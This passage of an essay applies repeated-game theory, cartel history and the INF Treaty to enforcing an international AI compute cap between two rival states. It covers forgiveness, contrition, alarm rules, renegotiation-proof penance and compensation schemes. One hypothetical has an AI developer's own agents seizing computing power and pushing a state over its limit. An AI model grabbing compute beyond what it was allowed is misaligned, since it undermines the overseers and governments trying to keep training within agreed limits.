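In period 3, A retaliates for a breach that never happened. In period 4, B copies A's retaliation, while A returns to the limit because it saw B comply in period 3. From then on they take turns racing, and each averages 1.9 on Gan's payoffs instead of 2.5.

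A second misreading can end the feud or make it worse. If B fails to notice that A raced in period 5, both keep the limit in period 6. If A instead thinks that B raced in period 5, both race in period 6 and carry on racing.

When misreadings are equally likely in both directions, the pair eventually spends a quarter of its time in restraint, half in alternating retaliation and a quarter in an open race. Each state then averages 0.25 × 2.5 + 0.5 × 1.9 + 0.25 × 1.0, or about 1.83. Making errors rarer doesn't raise this long-run average, because feuds start less often but last longer. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, likewise found that tit for tat performs drastically worse with even arbitrarily little noise.

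The direction of the errors matters too. In *Simulating International Cooperation under Uncertainty*, Signorino (1996) studied security and trade disputes and found that errors that turn defection into cooperation can end feuds between forgiving players, though they also expose those players to exploitation. Errors that turn cooperation into defection do more harm, and Signorino thought they were more common between states. In an AI agreement, retaliation would probably be open, so the rival would seldom mistake it for cooperation. If false alarms were the only errors, two states using tit for tat would end up racing permanently, with a payoff of 1.0 each.

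### How much generosity is safe

Molander's remedy was to add some unconditional generosity. Under generous tit for tat, a state always answers restraint with restraint but ignores a random share of apparent breaches, so each act of retaliation may be the last. In a 1992 simulation by Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund, strategies close to constant defection spread first, then a near-strict tit for tat displaced them, and then generous tit for tat took over. In *Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma*, Grim (1996) cites that simulation as evidence that strict tit for tat does not win when there are random errors.

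The largest share of breaches that a state can safely forgive is the smaller of

1 − (T − R) / (R − S) and (R − P) / (T − P).

Here T is the payoff from racing while the rival keeps the limit, R the payoff when both keep it, P the payoff when both race, and S the payoff from keeping it while the rival races. The first expression deters a state that cheats once and then accepts its punishment. Such a state gains T − R by cheating and loses R − S in the next period if the rival retaliates. The second expression deters a state that always races, which earns T when the rival forgives it and P otherwise.

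With T = 3.2, R = 2.5, P = 1.0 and S = 0.6, the two expressions are 0.63 and 0.68, so a state could forgive up to 63% of breaches. With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 that researchers often use, the limit is one-third. *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) gives the same share for generous tit for tat.

The formula assumes that errors are rare and players are very patient. A discount factor of 0.9 lowers the limit from 63% to 59%, and adding a 5% chance of misreading the rival in either direction lowers it to 55%. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) reports simulations of related models in which evolving players lose efficiency in some games once noise reaches about 1 in 100.

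A state should also stay well below the limit. The next table gives results for two very patient states that misread each other 5% of the time in either direction.

| Share of apparent breaches forgiven | Average payoff when both follow the rule | Net result of a single breach |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.83 | loses 1.01 |
| 10% | 2.20 | loses 0.84 |
| 30% | 2.38 | loses 0.50 |
| 50% | 2.44 | loses 0.16 |
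| 60% | 2.46 | gains 0.02 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first 30% of forgiveness. Forgiving more than that adds little to the value of restraint and removes most of the penalty for cheating. It also leaves the forgiving state badly exposed if it has misjudged its rival. With error-free monitoring and 63% forgiveness, a rival that always raced would average 2.39, only slightly less than it would get by complying, while the forgiving state would average 0.75.

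The table assumes that each state notices 95% of breaches. If it notices only 32%, with a 5% false-alarm rate, a breach raises the chance of retaliation by 27 percentage points. The expected loss is then 0.27 × 1.9, or about 0.51, which is less than the gain of 0.7. One period of retaliation is too weak to deter cheating even if the state forgives nothing, because the monitoring system misses most breaches. If the state noticed 50% of breaches, it could forgive about 18% of alarms and still deter cheating. Forgiveness therefore suits a declared site with good meters much better than a search for hidden sites, where a state needs a longer punishment.

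### Accepting blame

Generosity does not require states to settle who was at fault. Under contrite tit for tat, the state that made the mistake instead accepts its punishment. Boerlijst and colleagues define the rule using each player's "standing". A player is in good standing if it has just cooperated, or if it defected while it was in good standing and its opponent was not. A contrite player defects only when it is in good standing and its opponent is not.

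Suppose an AI developer's own agents seize computing power and push state B over the limit for one period. B loses its good standing. In the next period, A races while B keeps the limit, which restores B's standing. Both then keep the limit, so no feud starts. Over the first two periods, each state gets 3.2 once and 0.6 once, for a total of 1.2 less than under uninterrupted restraint.

*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) compared generosity and contrition using tournaments, simulations and theory. Generosity was highly effective against players that had not adapted to noise. Against players that had adapted, contrition restored cooperation faster and without the risk of exploitation. A third rule, Pavlov, in which a player changes its move after a low payoff, was not robust. But Wu and Axelrod studied errors in carrying out a choice, which both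 players could see afterwards.

Contrition breaks down when one side misperceives what the other did. If A mistakes B's smelter for a training cluster and races in response, A thinks B has lost its standing, while B thinks A raced without provocation. Each waits for the other to accept punishment. Boerlijst and colleagues found that a contrite strategy cannot persist when such errors occur. Herrera and Kydd (2024), in *Don't Look Back in Anger*, add that two states may agree on what happened but disagree about whether it was a breach. Contrition is therefore a sensible rule for accidents that the responsible government admits or a joint inspectorate confirms, but not for disputed satellite images.

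### Waiting for a second alarm

A state can also ignore the first alarm and respond only to a second. Many people do this in the laboratory. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 volunteers at Harvard play repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money. After each round, the game continued with probability 7/8. In the main treatments, the computer reversed each player's intended move with probability 1/8. Players saw their partner's final move and learned when the computer had reversed their own, but not when it had reversed their partner's. The researchers varied the benefit that cooperation gave the partner from 1.5 to 4 times its cost, and at the highest ratio they also ran games with error rates of 1/16 and zero.

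At that ratio, players who had cooperated so far kept cooperating after their partner's first defection in 42% of cases when there were no errors, 77% when the error rate was 1/16, and 66% when it was 1/8. After punishing a partner, they returned to cooperation 19%, 47% and 32% of the time, in the same order. Overall cooperation was 78%, 82% and 59%, so players coped well with the lower error rate and much less well with the higher one.

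Leniency raised scores, though not by much compared with tit for tat. At the highest ratio and an error rate of 1/8, a player who defected only after two defections in a row could expect 29.7 points a game against the actual mix of opponents, compared with 29.0 for tit for tat, 24.0 for never forgiving a defection and 21.0 for always defecting. Games averaged about eight rounds, which left little time for feuds to develop, so the advantage over tit for tat might be larger in a long relationship. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an atlas of replication studies, lists one replication, from 2016, which succeeded. In an experiment by Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar, noise reduced cooperation with a partner who reciprocated strictly, but a more generous partner overcame the problem.

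However, Fudenberg and colleagues calculated that a player could exploit the rule of waiting for two defections by alternating between defection and cooperation. Hardly any of their subjects did so, but a government with a planning staff and months to study the agreement would be more likely to discover this strategy.

The same weakness is serious in an AI agreement. For example, a public alarm might have a false-alarm probability of 5% and a detection probability of 32%, with errors independent from one period to the next. The last column is for a state that breaches the limit until an alarm goes off, complies until that alarm no longer counts towards a suspension, and then breaches the limit again.

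| Suspend the limit after | Average wait if both comply | Average wait if one state breaches every period | Breaches before suspension by a state that pauses after alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 20 periods | 3.1 periods | 3.1 |
| Two alarms in a row | 420 periods | 12.9 periods | 62.5 |
| Two alarms within eight periods | 86 periods | 6.5 periods | 10.4 |

If each period lasts three months, requiring two alarms in a row reduces false suspensions from one every 5 years to one every 105. But a state that breaches constantly can then expect to go more than three years before a suspension, instead of about nine months. The state that pauses after each alarm can breach in three periods out of four, and it will do so for about 20 years on average before a false alarm follows a true one.

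Counting alarms over eight periods removes most of that opportunity and still makes false suspensions a quarter as common as under a one-alarm rule, but it doesn't fully deter cheating. With a discount factor of 0.9, a state with no recent alarms would gain from a breach under either two-alarm rule, even if suspension were permanent. At 0.965, the threat of permanent suspension would deter that state under the eight-period rule but not under the rule requiring two alarms in a row.

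A longer record makes repeated cheating easier to recognise. An honest state has only a 1.6% chance of four or more alarms in 20 periods, against at least 84% for one that breaches and pauses for a single period after each alarm. The agreement could therefore count alarms over both a short and a long period, which would also catch a state that repeatedly goes slightly over its limit. *Accident or Intention*, by Au and Nau, describes a program that instead learns an opponent's usual behaviour and treats a sudden departure from it as a possible accident until later moves show whether the behaviour has changed. That would help with an honest rival, but a state that had built up a good record could use it to get away with one large breach.

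These figures all depend on the errors being independent, but errors like the one about the smelter tend to recur. If one false alarm had an 80% chance of producing another in the next period, a two-alarm rule would prevent only about a fifth of the false suspensions it is meant to prevent. The second alarm should therefore come from a different kind of evidence, such as electricity records if the first came from a satellite image.

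### Forgiving an alarm and ending a suspension

Forgiving an alarm means that neither state responds and the limit stays in force. Ending a suspension means that both states return to the limit after they have responded. Deciding whether to forgive requires evidence about what a state did, while deciding whether to end a suspension requires evidence about what both states will do next.

Forgiving alarms at random doesn't help when the alarm is public and both states suspend the limit for an agreed number of periods, as in Green and Porter's model. The shared timetable already prevents a feud. Ignoring half of all alarms would halve both p and q and leave the likelihood ratio at 6.4. Restraint would still be worth at most 1.37, but the states would have to suspend the limit for 5.2 periods instead of 2.2 to deter cheating.

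An inspection can do better because it distinguishes some honest states from cheats. Suppose it clears 90% of honest states after a false alarm and 10% of violators after a true one. The probability that an honest state faces an uncleared alarm falls from 5% to 0.5%, while the probability for a violator falls only from 32% to 28.8%. The likelihood ratio rises to 58 and the value of restraint to 1.49. A state should therefore earn forgiveness through something a violator would find hard to produce, such as a prompt visit or a re-run of a declared job. A good explanation or a friendly relationship shouldn't be enough, since a cheat can offer both.

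The states should be able to end a suspension without agreeing on who caused it, since after a false alarm neither would have anything to confess. Herrera and Kydd tested this in an evolutionary computer tournament in which players could disagree about the past. Strategies that required atonement did worse than those that didn't. One of the successful rules retaliates after being exploited but returns to cooperation after a round of mutual punishment, whoever started it.

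Herrera and Kydd also point to relations between the United States and China after the violent suppression of the Tiananmen protests in 1989. The two governments never agreed on what had caused the protests or whether the response was legitimate, but they punished each other for a limited time and then resumed cooperation. This case shows that rivals can resume cooperation without settling their dispute, although neither side had to verify a hidden technical limit.

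For AI, the states would need evidence that both were ready to comply again, besides any concession required of a proven violator. Each could show that its declared clusters had returned to permitted work and that its meters worked. They would also have to deal with whatever caused the alarm, by placing a disputed site under inspection or correcting the instrument. Otherwise the same smelter could trigger another suspension in the first period after they resumed.

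The states should resume restraint on the same date if they can, because a state that resumes alone gets 0.6 while its rival gets 3.2. If they can't agree on a date, a single period of unilateral restraint may still be worth trying. The state gets 0.4 less in that period than it would by racing, but if the attempt restores the agreement for good, it gets 1.5 more in each later period. With a discount factor of 0.9, the attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is more than about 3%.

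Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013) found in *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* that a similar approach supported stable cooperation despite noise and exploitation. Their Forgiver strategy punishes a defection once and then tries to restore cooperation, even if the opponent has defected again. A state offering to restore cooperation should announce how long the offer will last, since a rival that could count on repeated offers would have little reason to accept one.

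## Making the punishment one that will be carried out

So far the states have forgiven alarms only where their rules allowed it, but they can also talk after an alarm, and both may then want to overlook it whatever the rules require. Under the agreement with a 5% false-alarm rate, a 32% detection probability and a three-period suspension, a suspension lowers each state's payoff by about 3.6 at a discount factor of 0.9. That is more than twice what each gains from a period of restraint. Calling off the suspension would spare both states that loss. But if B can count on A to call it off, B has no reason to fear a suspension and will breach the limit.

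The wish to cancel a punishment is strongest when the alarm that triggered it is probably false. In Green and Porter's model, every alarm is false while the agreement works, so a diplomat who proposes ignoring one will be right that nobody cheated.

### Acting alone and agreeing together

A threat can fail in two ways, and each needs its own test. The unilateral test asks whether the injured state, acting alone, would rather answer than wait. A threat to suspend the limit passes on the running payoffs, because a state that expects its rival to race gets 1.0 by racing and 0.6 by waiting. (Gan finds that it can fail when racing is very dangerous.)

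Tit for tat fails the unilateral test if the states are patient. After one breach by B, A can retaliate and start the alternating feud described earlier, in which A gets 3.2, then 0.6, then 3.2 again, or it can ignore the breach and get 2.5 every period. A does better by retaliating only if its discount factor is below about 0.37. This may matter to real players too. *It's Payback time* reanalyses the noisy experiment by Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber using "Payback", a strategy that resembles tit for tat but is sustainable in equilibrium. Most of the support that the data had seemed to give to tit for tat goes to Payback instead.

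A punishment fails the joint test if the two states would agree to cancel it when it falls due. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, call an agreement weakly renegotiation-proof if it never leads to a future that both states like less than another future the same agreement offers. Bernheim and Ray reached the same definition independently that year. Friedman's permanent race passes the unilateral test but fails the joint one, because after a breach it gives each state 1.0 for ever, and both would rather go back to the 2.5 they had before. A fixed suspension fails the joint test for the same reason.

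A poor agreement can still pass the joint test. Two states that race from the start pass it because they have nothing better to go back to. Farrell and Maskin therefore add a stronger test, which an agreement passes only if no other weakly renegotiation-proof agreement would be better for both states at any point.

### Making the violator hold back alone

In 1983 Joseph Farrell conjectured that, in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, only constant racing would survive renegotiation. Van Damme (1986) disproved this in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, using a punishment that benefits the injured party. A review of the published version (1989) calls Farrell's conjecture "spectacularly wrong".

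The punishment is a kind of penance. If B breaches the limit:

1. B keeps the limit in the next period while A races, so B gets 0.6 and A gets 3.2.
2. If B has held back as required, both states then return to the limit.
3. If B has raced instead, it has to start its penance again.

With perfect monitoring, the running payoffs satisfy every condition. B gains 0.7 from a breach and loses 1.9 in the next period, so a discount factor of at least 0.37 deters it. Once the penance is due, B could gain 0.4 by racing instead, but it would then lose 1.9 by serving the penance a period later, so it does better to accept the penance if its discount factor is at least 0.21. A gets 3.2 by insisting on the penance and only 2.5 by forgiving the breach, so it will refuse B's request for a pardon.

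The penance can also last longer. At a discount factor of 0.9, B would accept up to 14 periods of it rather than race for good. Farrell and Maskin report van Damme's result that, in this game, cooperation withstands renegotiation at every discount factor at which some credible threat could support it. The minimum here is 0.32, and the states can sustain cooperation at that level by using a public draw to make some penances longer than one period.

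B might still offer A a concession, such as a payment or access to B's chips, to avoid the penance. A one-period penance lowers B's payoff by 1.9 and raises A's by only 0.7, so both would prefer a concession worth something in between. A concession worth barely 0.7 would satisfy A but would not deter the next breach, because B would make the concession one period after gaining from the breach. At a discount factor of 0.9, the concession has to lower B's payoff by at least 0.78, and A should not accept less.

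The prisoner's dilemma is an unusually favourable case, because one state can hurt the other as much as possible while doing better than it would under the agreement. In Farrell and Maskin's example of two firms that compete on price, a deal to share the full monopoly profit survives only if each firm gets almost a third of it. In another of their games, no cooperation survives. Evans and Maskin (1989), in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games*, found that such cases are exceptional, because almost every two-player game has an efficient agreement that passes the weaker joint test if the players are patient enough. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, found a mistake in one of Farrell and Maskin's proofs and repaired it with slightly stricter conditions. Van Damme's penance does not depend on that proof, because it can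 be checked directly as above.

Applied literally to AI, penance would mean that A trained models far above the cap while B held back. On Gan's assumptions, this would double the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 20%. A temporary cut in B's compute allowance is safer. B might have to stay at 80% of its normal cap for two quarters, with the idle chips under seal, while A's cap stayed the same. A would gain ground on B without any extra training, so it would have little reason to agree to a pardon. Sabotage would also hit only the violator, but it would not rely on the violator's cooperation. For the cut to deter a breach, B must lose more from it than it would gain from the breach, after allowing for the chance that the breach goes unnoticed.

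### When both states have to suffer

If the evidence doesn't show who cheated, the states can't single out one of them for a cut, so only the joint suspension is left. Under Farrell and Maskin's definition, they would always cancel it. David Pearce proposed a rival definition in 1987, and Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti developed it for symmetric games in 1993. It permits periods that both states dislike. An agreement fails only if some other self-enforcing agreement would never leave them as badly off as this one does at its worst.

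A government that wants to skip a suspension has to explain what will keep the limit in force afterwards. If every workable agreement needs a suspension at least as painful as this one, skipping it means giving up the limit.

Pearce's definition favours milder suspensions than the earlier calculations did. In the bell-curve example, a trigger with a 1% false-alarm rate and a six-period suspension was worth more on average than one with a 5% rate and a 2.2-period suspension. But at the start of the longer suspension, each state can expect only 0.76 more per period than it would get from racing permanently, compared with 1.08 at the start of the shorter one. States facing six periods of racing could fairly object that a different workable agreement would never have put them in this position, which makes the longer suspension harder to carry out.

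Theory can't settle which definition better describes how governments bargain. Safronov and Strulovici take another approach in *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, where the players make explicit proposals to change course. The players can then deter a proposal to cancel a punishment by switching to a course that is worse for whoever made it. A treaty could imitate this by adding a month to the penance of any state that asks to end it early without new evidence. That would discourage self-serving requests, but it would also discourage some honest states from asking.

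### Moving value instead of destroying it

Penance can also reduce the loss of g / (L − 1) per period that false alarms cause under joint suspensions. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Eric Maskin proved in 1994 that sufficiently patient players can avoid nearly all of this loss if the evidence meets two conditions, which the blog post *Folk theorems by FLM (1994)* (2005) summarises. The evidence must distinguish each player's possible actions from one another, and one player's cheating from another's. The market price in Green and Porter's cartel fails the second condition.

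Suppose each state has its own meter, with a 5% false-alarm rate and a 32% detection probability, and the errors are independent. The discount factor is 0.9.

| Response to an alarm | Value of restraint per period |
|---|---|
| Both states suspend the limit for three periods after either alarm | 1.21 |
| The accused state serves a two-period penance, unless both alarms go off | 1.42 |
| No false alarms at all | 1.50 |

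Penance recovers most of the loss because the state that did nothing wrong gets something back when its rival is accused. It still wastes some value because the accused state loses more than the other state gains.

A transfer of allowance could waste less. Under Gan's formulas, strategic control is worth 4 in total, and moving one percentage point of it from B to A in a period of restraint takes 0.036 from B and gives A the same amount. An alarm at B's site might permanently change the expected split of control from 50:50 to 42:58, which at a discount factor of 0.9 would be just enough to deter a breach. An alarm at A's site would move the split back. Two honest states would gain from false alarms as often as they lost, so on average neither would lose anything from the errors.

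Patience matters because smaller transfers of control are enough to deter patient states. A state with 42% of control has more to gain by cheating than one with half, with a temptation of 0.99 rather than 0.7. After a run of false alarms, an honest state could fall so far behind that it would choose to breach. At a discount factor of 0.99, a shift of less than one percentage point is enough to deter, so the split can stay near even through many errors. The main practical difficulty would be deciding how much compute corresponds to a percentage point of control, which nobody has estimated well.

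### Which evidence names the violator

A gap in the world's chip records usually doesn't reveal who broke the agreement, as a meter at a declared site would. Even the location of an undeclared data center doesn't settle who is responsible, because the tenant may be a foreign company. The agreement would therefore have to make each state answerable for everything on its territory and for what its companies rent abroad.

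New hardware could improve the chip records. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose fitting AI chips with a tamper-resistant processor that would let others verify what the chip has done and will do. An international body would keep a registry of chip factories, relevant chips and data centres. If a chip went missing, the body could ask its last registered holder to account for it. Aarne and Petrie accept that some people would still obtain small amounts of unregistered computing power, and chips sold before the scheme began would need separate treatment.

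Such processors might also carry out the penance. Their designs include an operating licence, and a treaty body could in principle renew fewer licences for a state under penance. The accused state would have to trust that mechanism, but Aarne and Petrie warn that a country supplying the processors could plant flaws in them and use those flaws to restrict its rival's chips in unexpected ways. They suggest that rivals design the hardware together or have each chip's output pass through two processors, one from each side.

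### Why an innocent state might refuse

An accused state that refuses a one-period penance gains 0.4 in payoff now and loses 1.9 later, whether or not it is guilty. A real government would care a great deal about whether it was guilty, because accepting a cut looks like a confession, at home and to other countries, and may invite further accusations.

B also has good reason to suspect A's accusations. A loses by raising a false alarm when the response is a joint suspension, but when the response is penance, A gains 0.7 in each period that B serves. This gain makes A willing to punish, but it also gives A a motive to invent breaches, and B knows this. If A's satellite images were the only evidence against B's smelter, B might refuse penance even if it believed that most of A's accusations were sincere.

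Penance therefore needs evidence that the accuser does not control, such as a jointly sealed meter or an inspectorate's own measurements. It may also help to describe the cut as an automatic adjustment to a reading that implies no guilt. A government could then accept it much as a driver accepts a higher insurance premium after an accident someone else caused. Accepting it will be easier if both states have already made a few brief cuts after false alarms. If B still refuses, A can only resort to a joint suspension, which both states may then want to cancel.

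### Five years to leave the INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty shows how these difficulties can combine. The treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed in 1987, banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Its on-site inspections ended in 2001. By the American account, Russia began testing a forbidden cruise missile later that decade. The United States publicly accused Russia in July 2014 but kept most of its evidence secret, and named the missile, the 9M729, only in late 2017. By then, American officials were saying that Russia had deployed it.

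Russia denied the charge throughout. It said the missile's range was below 500 kilometres, and it accused the United States of its own breaches, including missile-defence launchers in Romania that Russia said could fire cruise missiles. The United States demanded that Russia verifiably destroy the missiles, which would have restored compliance without any extra penalty, but Russia refused. In February 2019 both countries suspended their obligations, and the United States gave six months' notice of withdrawal. The treaty ended on 2 August, and the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile 16 days later.

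The delay looks more like a problem with the unilateral test than the joint cancellation that renegotiation theory predicts, because the two governments never agreed to forget the breach. The United States had no comparable missile ready in 2014, and withdrawing would have freed Russia to deploy openly and let it blame Washington for the treaty's collapse, so waiting was probably more attractive for several years. The eventual withdrawal is only weak evidence that threats of this kind are believable, because China, which was not bound by the treaty, had built many such missiles, and this gave American officials another reason to leave.

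By the earlier calculation, even a permanent race does not deter a breach if the race starts more than about two years and eight months afterward. The United States suspended its obligations more than four and a half years after its public accusation.

Before that, the United States had partly addressed this problem by funding research, from late 2017, on a missile of its own, which the treaty allowed as long as nobody flight-tested it. An AI agreement could similarly let an injured state build and power a reserve cluster but not use it for training until a finding is made. That would shorten the delay and make the threat more credible, though the state might be tempted to use the cluster to break out of the agreement.

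### What people do when they can talk

In *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, Cooper and Kühn (2014) tested a prediction of renegotiation theory on students at Case Western Reserve University. Players in pairs each chose a low, medium or high price in each of two periods. If both chose high throughout, each earned 60 points in the first period and 120 in the second, for a total of 180. A player could cheat in the first period by choosing medium while the other chose high, and earn 114. The only threat that made cheating unprofitable was for both to choose low in the second period, which earned each of them 30 and left the cheater with a total of 144. If the victim forgave the cheater and both chose high, the cheater's total was 234.

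The players completed ten rounds without communication, with a new partner each time, and cooperation nearly vanished. Some could then chat before the first period only. Others could also chat between the two periods, when they had an incentive to agree on a pardon. Cooperation was higher with this second chat than without it and did not decline over the remaining rounds, although theory predicts that the second chat will destroy cooperation.

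The players did try to cancel punishments. After one player cheated on an agreement, at least one of the pair proposed the high price in 89% of conversations, and 64% of those pairs then achieved it. Cheaters often kept the money they had gained. But 73% of the victims scolded the cheater, one of them with "you know, they shoot you for that in Texas". Cooper and Kühn think most players behaved well to avoid such messages.

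That explanation is plausible but incomplete. Of the 76 players, 56 were never told off, and they broke 2% of their agreements. The other 20 broke 49% and did not improve after being scolded. Part of this difference is due to how the groups are defined, since players were told off for cheating. Still, the persistent cheats show that reproach does not work on everyone. Cooper and Kühn caution that people who decide in groups, or who feel loyal to an organisation, may mind reproach less. Ministers deciding about a secret training run fit that description, and their own side might even praise them for approving it.

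The experiment is more useful on how to word a threat. When players could chat only before the first period, receiving an explicit threat lowered a player's chance of cheating by 26 percentage points. When players instead chose messages from a fixed menu, they threatened punishment more often, but 90% of their threats were to choose the medium price, which would still have left the cheater with 204 points, and cooperation collapsed. A treaty that provides only for "appropriate measures" after a breach risks the same result, so its drafters should specify how large the cut in allowance will be and check that it exceeds what a violator could gain.

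## Checking the theory against cartels and laboratory games

Cooper and Kühn's players met for only two periods and knew exactly what their partners had charged. Cartel members dealt with one another for years, relied on sales figures they could not fully trust, and had a lot of money at stake. Economists have also run longer laboratory games in which they vary what the players can see.

### A railway cartel's price wars

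The Joint Executive Committee, the cartel that prompted Green and Porter's model, was a group of railways that carried grain, flour and provisions from Chicago to the Atlantic coast in the 1880s. It was legal at the time, so it could openly set a rate and allot each railway a share of the traffic. Its figures were published every week, and Porter (1983) used them in *A Study of Cartel Stability* to test whether the cartel had switched between collusion and price wars.

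The data cover 328 weeks, from January 1880 to April 1886. *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886* (Mariuzzo and Walsh, 2013) gives an average official rate of about 25 cents per 100 pounds of grain, with a low of 12.5 cents and a high of 40. A fall in the rate could reflect either a price war or competition from ships on the Great Lakes, which ran whenever the lakes were free of ice. Porter therefore estimated two equations together. One explained the tonnage by the rate and by whether the lakes were open. The other explained the rate by the tonnage, by changes in the railways' membership and lines, and by a hidden switch between collusion and competition. Porter looked for the switches that made the recorded rates and tonnages most likely.

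Porter rejected the hypothesis that no switch took place between collusion and price wars. Other things being equal, the rate was about two-thirds higher in collusive weeks than in price wars, and the railways carried about a third less grain. Their revenue was therefore only about 11% higher, though carrying less grain also reduced their costs.

The exact timing of the price wars is harder to establish. Porter's method classifies 246 weeks as collusive, while press reports from the time imply only 203. Comparing the yearly totals shows that the two must differ on at least 57 weeks, more than a sixth of the period. The parties to an AI agreement could similarly disagree about whether a suspension had begun, unless they announced it.

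Porter's test doesn't establish what started the price wars. Ellison's *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee* (1994) compares two explanations. In Green and Porter's theory, an unexpected slump starts a price war because the firms cannot rule out cheating. In Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner's, firms can see demand in advance and are most tempted to cheat when it is unusually high. Ellison also looked for traces of actual cheating, such as one railway carrying an unusually large share of the traffic. These traces explained little, while unexpected changes in demand explained more, which gave Green and Porter's theory some support.

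Mariuzzo and Walsh traced the shocks to the grain market. They compared the price of grain in New York with the price futures traders had expected, and found that the traders' forecasting errors set off the cartel's unstable periods. The yearly opening and closing of the lakes also affected rates, but it was predictable and did not start price wars.

So the railways do seem to have fought price wars over events that none of them had caused, which fits the model. But firms in the model can't see the shock that hits them, whereas the railways could read grain prices in the newspaper and allow for them. Perhaps a slump made the old terms unacceptable to some members. *Cartel stability and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880-1886* finds that the entry of new railways, as well as unexpected demand shocks, helped push the official rate down. *The JEC Revisited* attributes the cartel's breakdowns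 to debt. It notes that a cartel of express companies, all of them creditors, had no breakdowns in the same years, and it shows in a model that heavily indebted firms are less likely to sustain a cartel.

### Why cartels end

The economists Levenstein and Suslow, in *Cartel bargaining and monitoring*, list three problems for any cartel, which are agreeing on terms, stopping members from cheating, and keeping newcomers out. The theory of repeated games is mostly about cheating. In a 2006 survey of research on many cartels, Levenstein and Suslow found that cartels lasted about five years on average, though many collapsed within a year or two and others survived for more than a decade. Cheating destroyed some cartels, but new competitors and failure to agree on new terms when conditions changed were bigger problems.

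Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow's 2011 study of 81 international cartels found that they lasted about eight years on average. Cartels that had a scheme for compensating members were less likely to break up of their own accord, and cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to do so. Cartels may retaliate only when they are already in trouble, so this doesn't prove that retaliation destroys them. The sample also leaves out cartels that the authorities never caught.

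### Making over-sellers pay

In the lysine cartel, members that had sold too much had to compensate those that had sold too little by buying from them. Buyers negotiated privately with each producer, so the members could not see one another's prices and watched tonnage instead. *Collusion under monitoring of sales* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2007) quotes a manager at the American producer ADM, who told a cartel meeting in March 1994 that if he could be sure of selling 67,000 tons that year, "I frankly don't care what you sell it for". ADM reported sales of 68,334 tons, 2% above its target.

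A follow-up paper, *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2011), describes how the members tracked sales. Each month the five producers reported their sales by telephone or mail to Kanji Mimoto of Ajinomoto, the largest producer, and he prepared a "scorecard" for the cartel's quarterly meetings. The forced purchases transferred profit to the seller as long as the price was above the cost of production, and they looked like ordinary trade.

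The citric acid cartel of 1991 to 1995 used a similar system and had Swiss auditors check the reports. In November 1991 it decided that one member, Haarmann and Reimer, should buy 7,000 tons from ADM. The vitamin producers compared market shares with quotas every quarter and adjusted their sales to match. Between 1989 and 1999, makers of vitamins A and E also used side payments like Haarmann and Reimer's purchase.

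The International Steel Agreement of 1926 is closer to a treaty, because it set quotas for whole countries. A country that exceeded its quota paid $4 a ton into a common fund, and one that fell short received $2 a ton. The agreement had no provision for a country that refused to pay.

Members did cheat on the reports. The lysine producer Cheil admitted giving the others misleading figures, and Ajinomoto hid 3,500 tons from the auditors, just under 5% of its 1992 quota. The agreement still largely worked. Harrington and Skrzypacz conclude that many well-documented cartels operated quite differently from the familiar picture, in which members answer every suspicion of cheating with a price war. But their evidence comes from cartels that kept records and ended up in court, and firms that colluded without ever meeting would have left few records or court cases.

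### Why a price war would not have worked

The 2007 paper also gives a reason for preferring compensation. Suppose that two firms share a market of fixed size, can see each other's sales but not prices, and agree to start a price war if either one's share exceeds 70%. A firm that cuts its price slightly raises its own chance of exceeding 70% and lowers its rival's by the same amount, so the total chance of a price war doesn't change. The likelihood ratio for a small price cut is therefore 1, and no shared punishment can deter it, however patient the firms are. If the size of the market responds slightly to prices, the firms can sustain a small amount of collusion.

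An AI agreement would have the same flaw if it suspended the limit whenever tests showed either state's models to be far ahead of the other's. Suppose the measured gap between two honest states follows a bell curve around zero, and the trigger goes off in 10% of periods, half of them because A seems too far ahead and half because B does. If B secretly advances by a fifth of a standard deviation, the chance of a suspension rises only to 10.7%. Yet the chance that B in particular seems too far ahead rises from 5% to 7.4%, so a penalty on the leader alone would give B more reason to comply. (A large secret advance is easier to deter. One of a full standard deviation raises the chance of a suspension to 26%.)

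Under compensation, each firm pays a fixed sum for every unit it sells, and the others divide the money. With two firms and a payment of $10, a firm that takes a sale from its rival pays $10 and loses the $10 that the rival would have paid it. Each sale it takes therefore costs it an extra $20, so undercutting is no longer worthwhile. An honest firm that sells more than usual by luck also pays, but it receives money when its luck turns. The firms start a price war only if someone fails to pay, and they can all see whether that has happened, so the harshest punishment no longer depends on the noisy evidence.

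The scheme gives firms a reason to under-report their sales. If everyone knew the size of the market, a false report would make the total wrong, and the firms could punish everyone until the reports added up. When the size of the market varies, a low total may be honest. In the 2011 model, the lower the reported total, the more likely the firms are to end the cartel, which makes hiding sales risky. This brings back some false alarms, and it works only if demand is fairly steady. If all levels of demand within a range are equally likely, the highest can be at most three times the lowest with three firms, or five-thirds of the lowest with five. With two firms, the only requirement is that demand never falls to zero.

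Harrington and Skrzypacz add that a firm can prove it made a sale by producing the invoice, but no document can prove it did not make one. Similarly, a state can show that its chips ran a declared job by running part of it again, but that doesn't show that its other chips were idle. An independent total helps in both cases, which is another reason to check declared chips against factory shipments.

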